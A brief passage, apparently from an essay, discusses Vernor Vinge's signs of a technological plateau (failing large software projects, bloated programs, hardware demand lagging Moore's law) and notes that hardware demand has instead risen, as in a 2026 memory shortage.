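Vinge's advice to watch for symptoms is more useful as a guide to real evidence. He listed signs of a plateau, including large software projects that fail, programs that grow with diminishing benefit, and demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law. People can look for these signs without believing in his worlds. So far, demand for hardware has done the opposite, as in the memory shortage of 2026.
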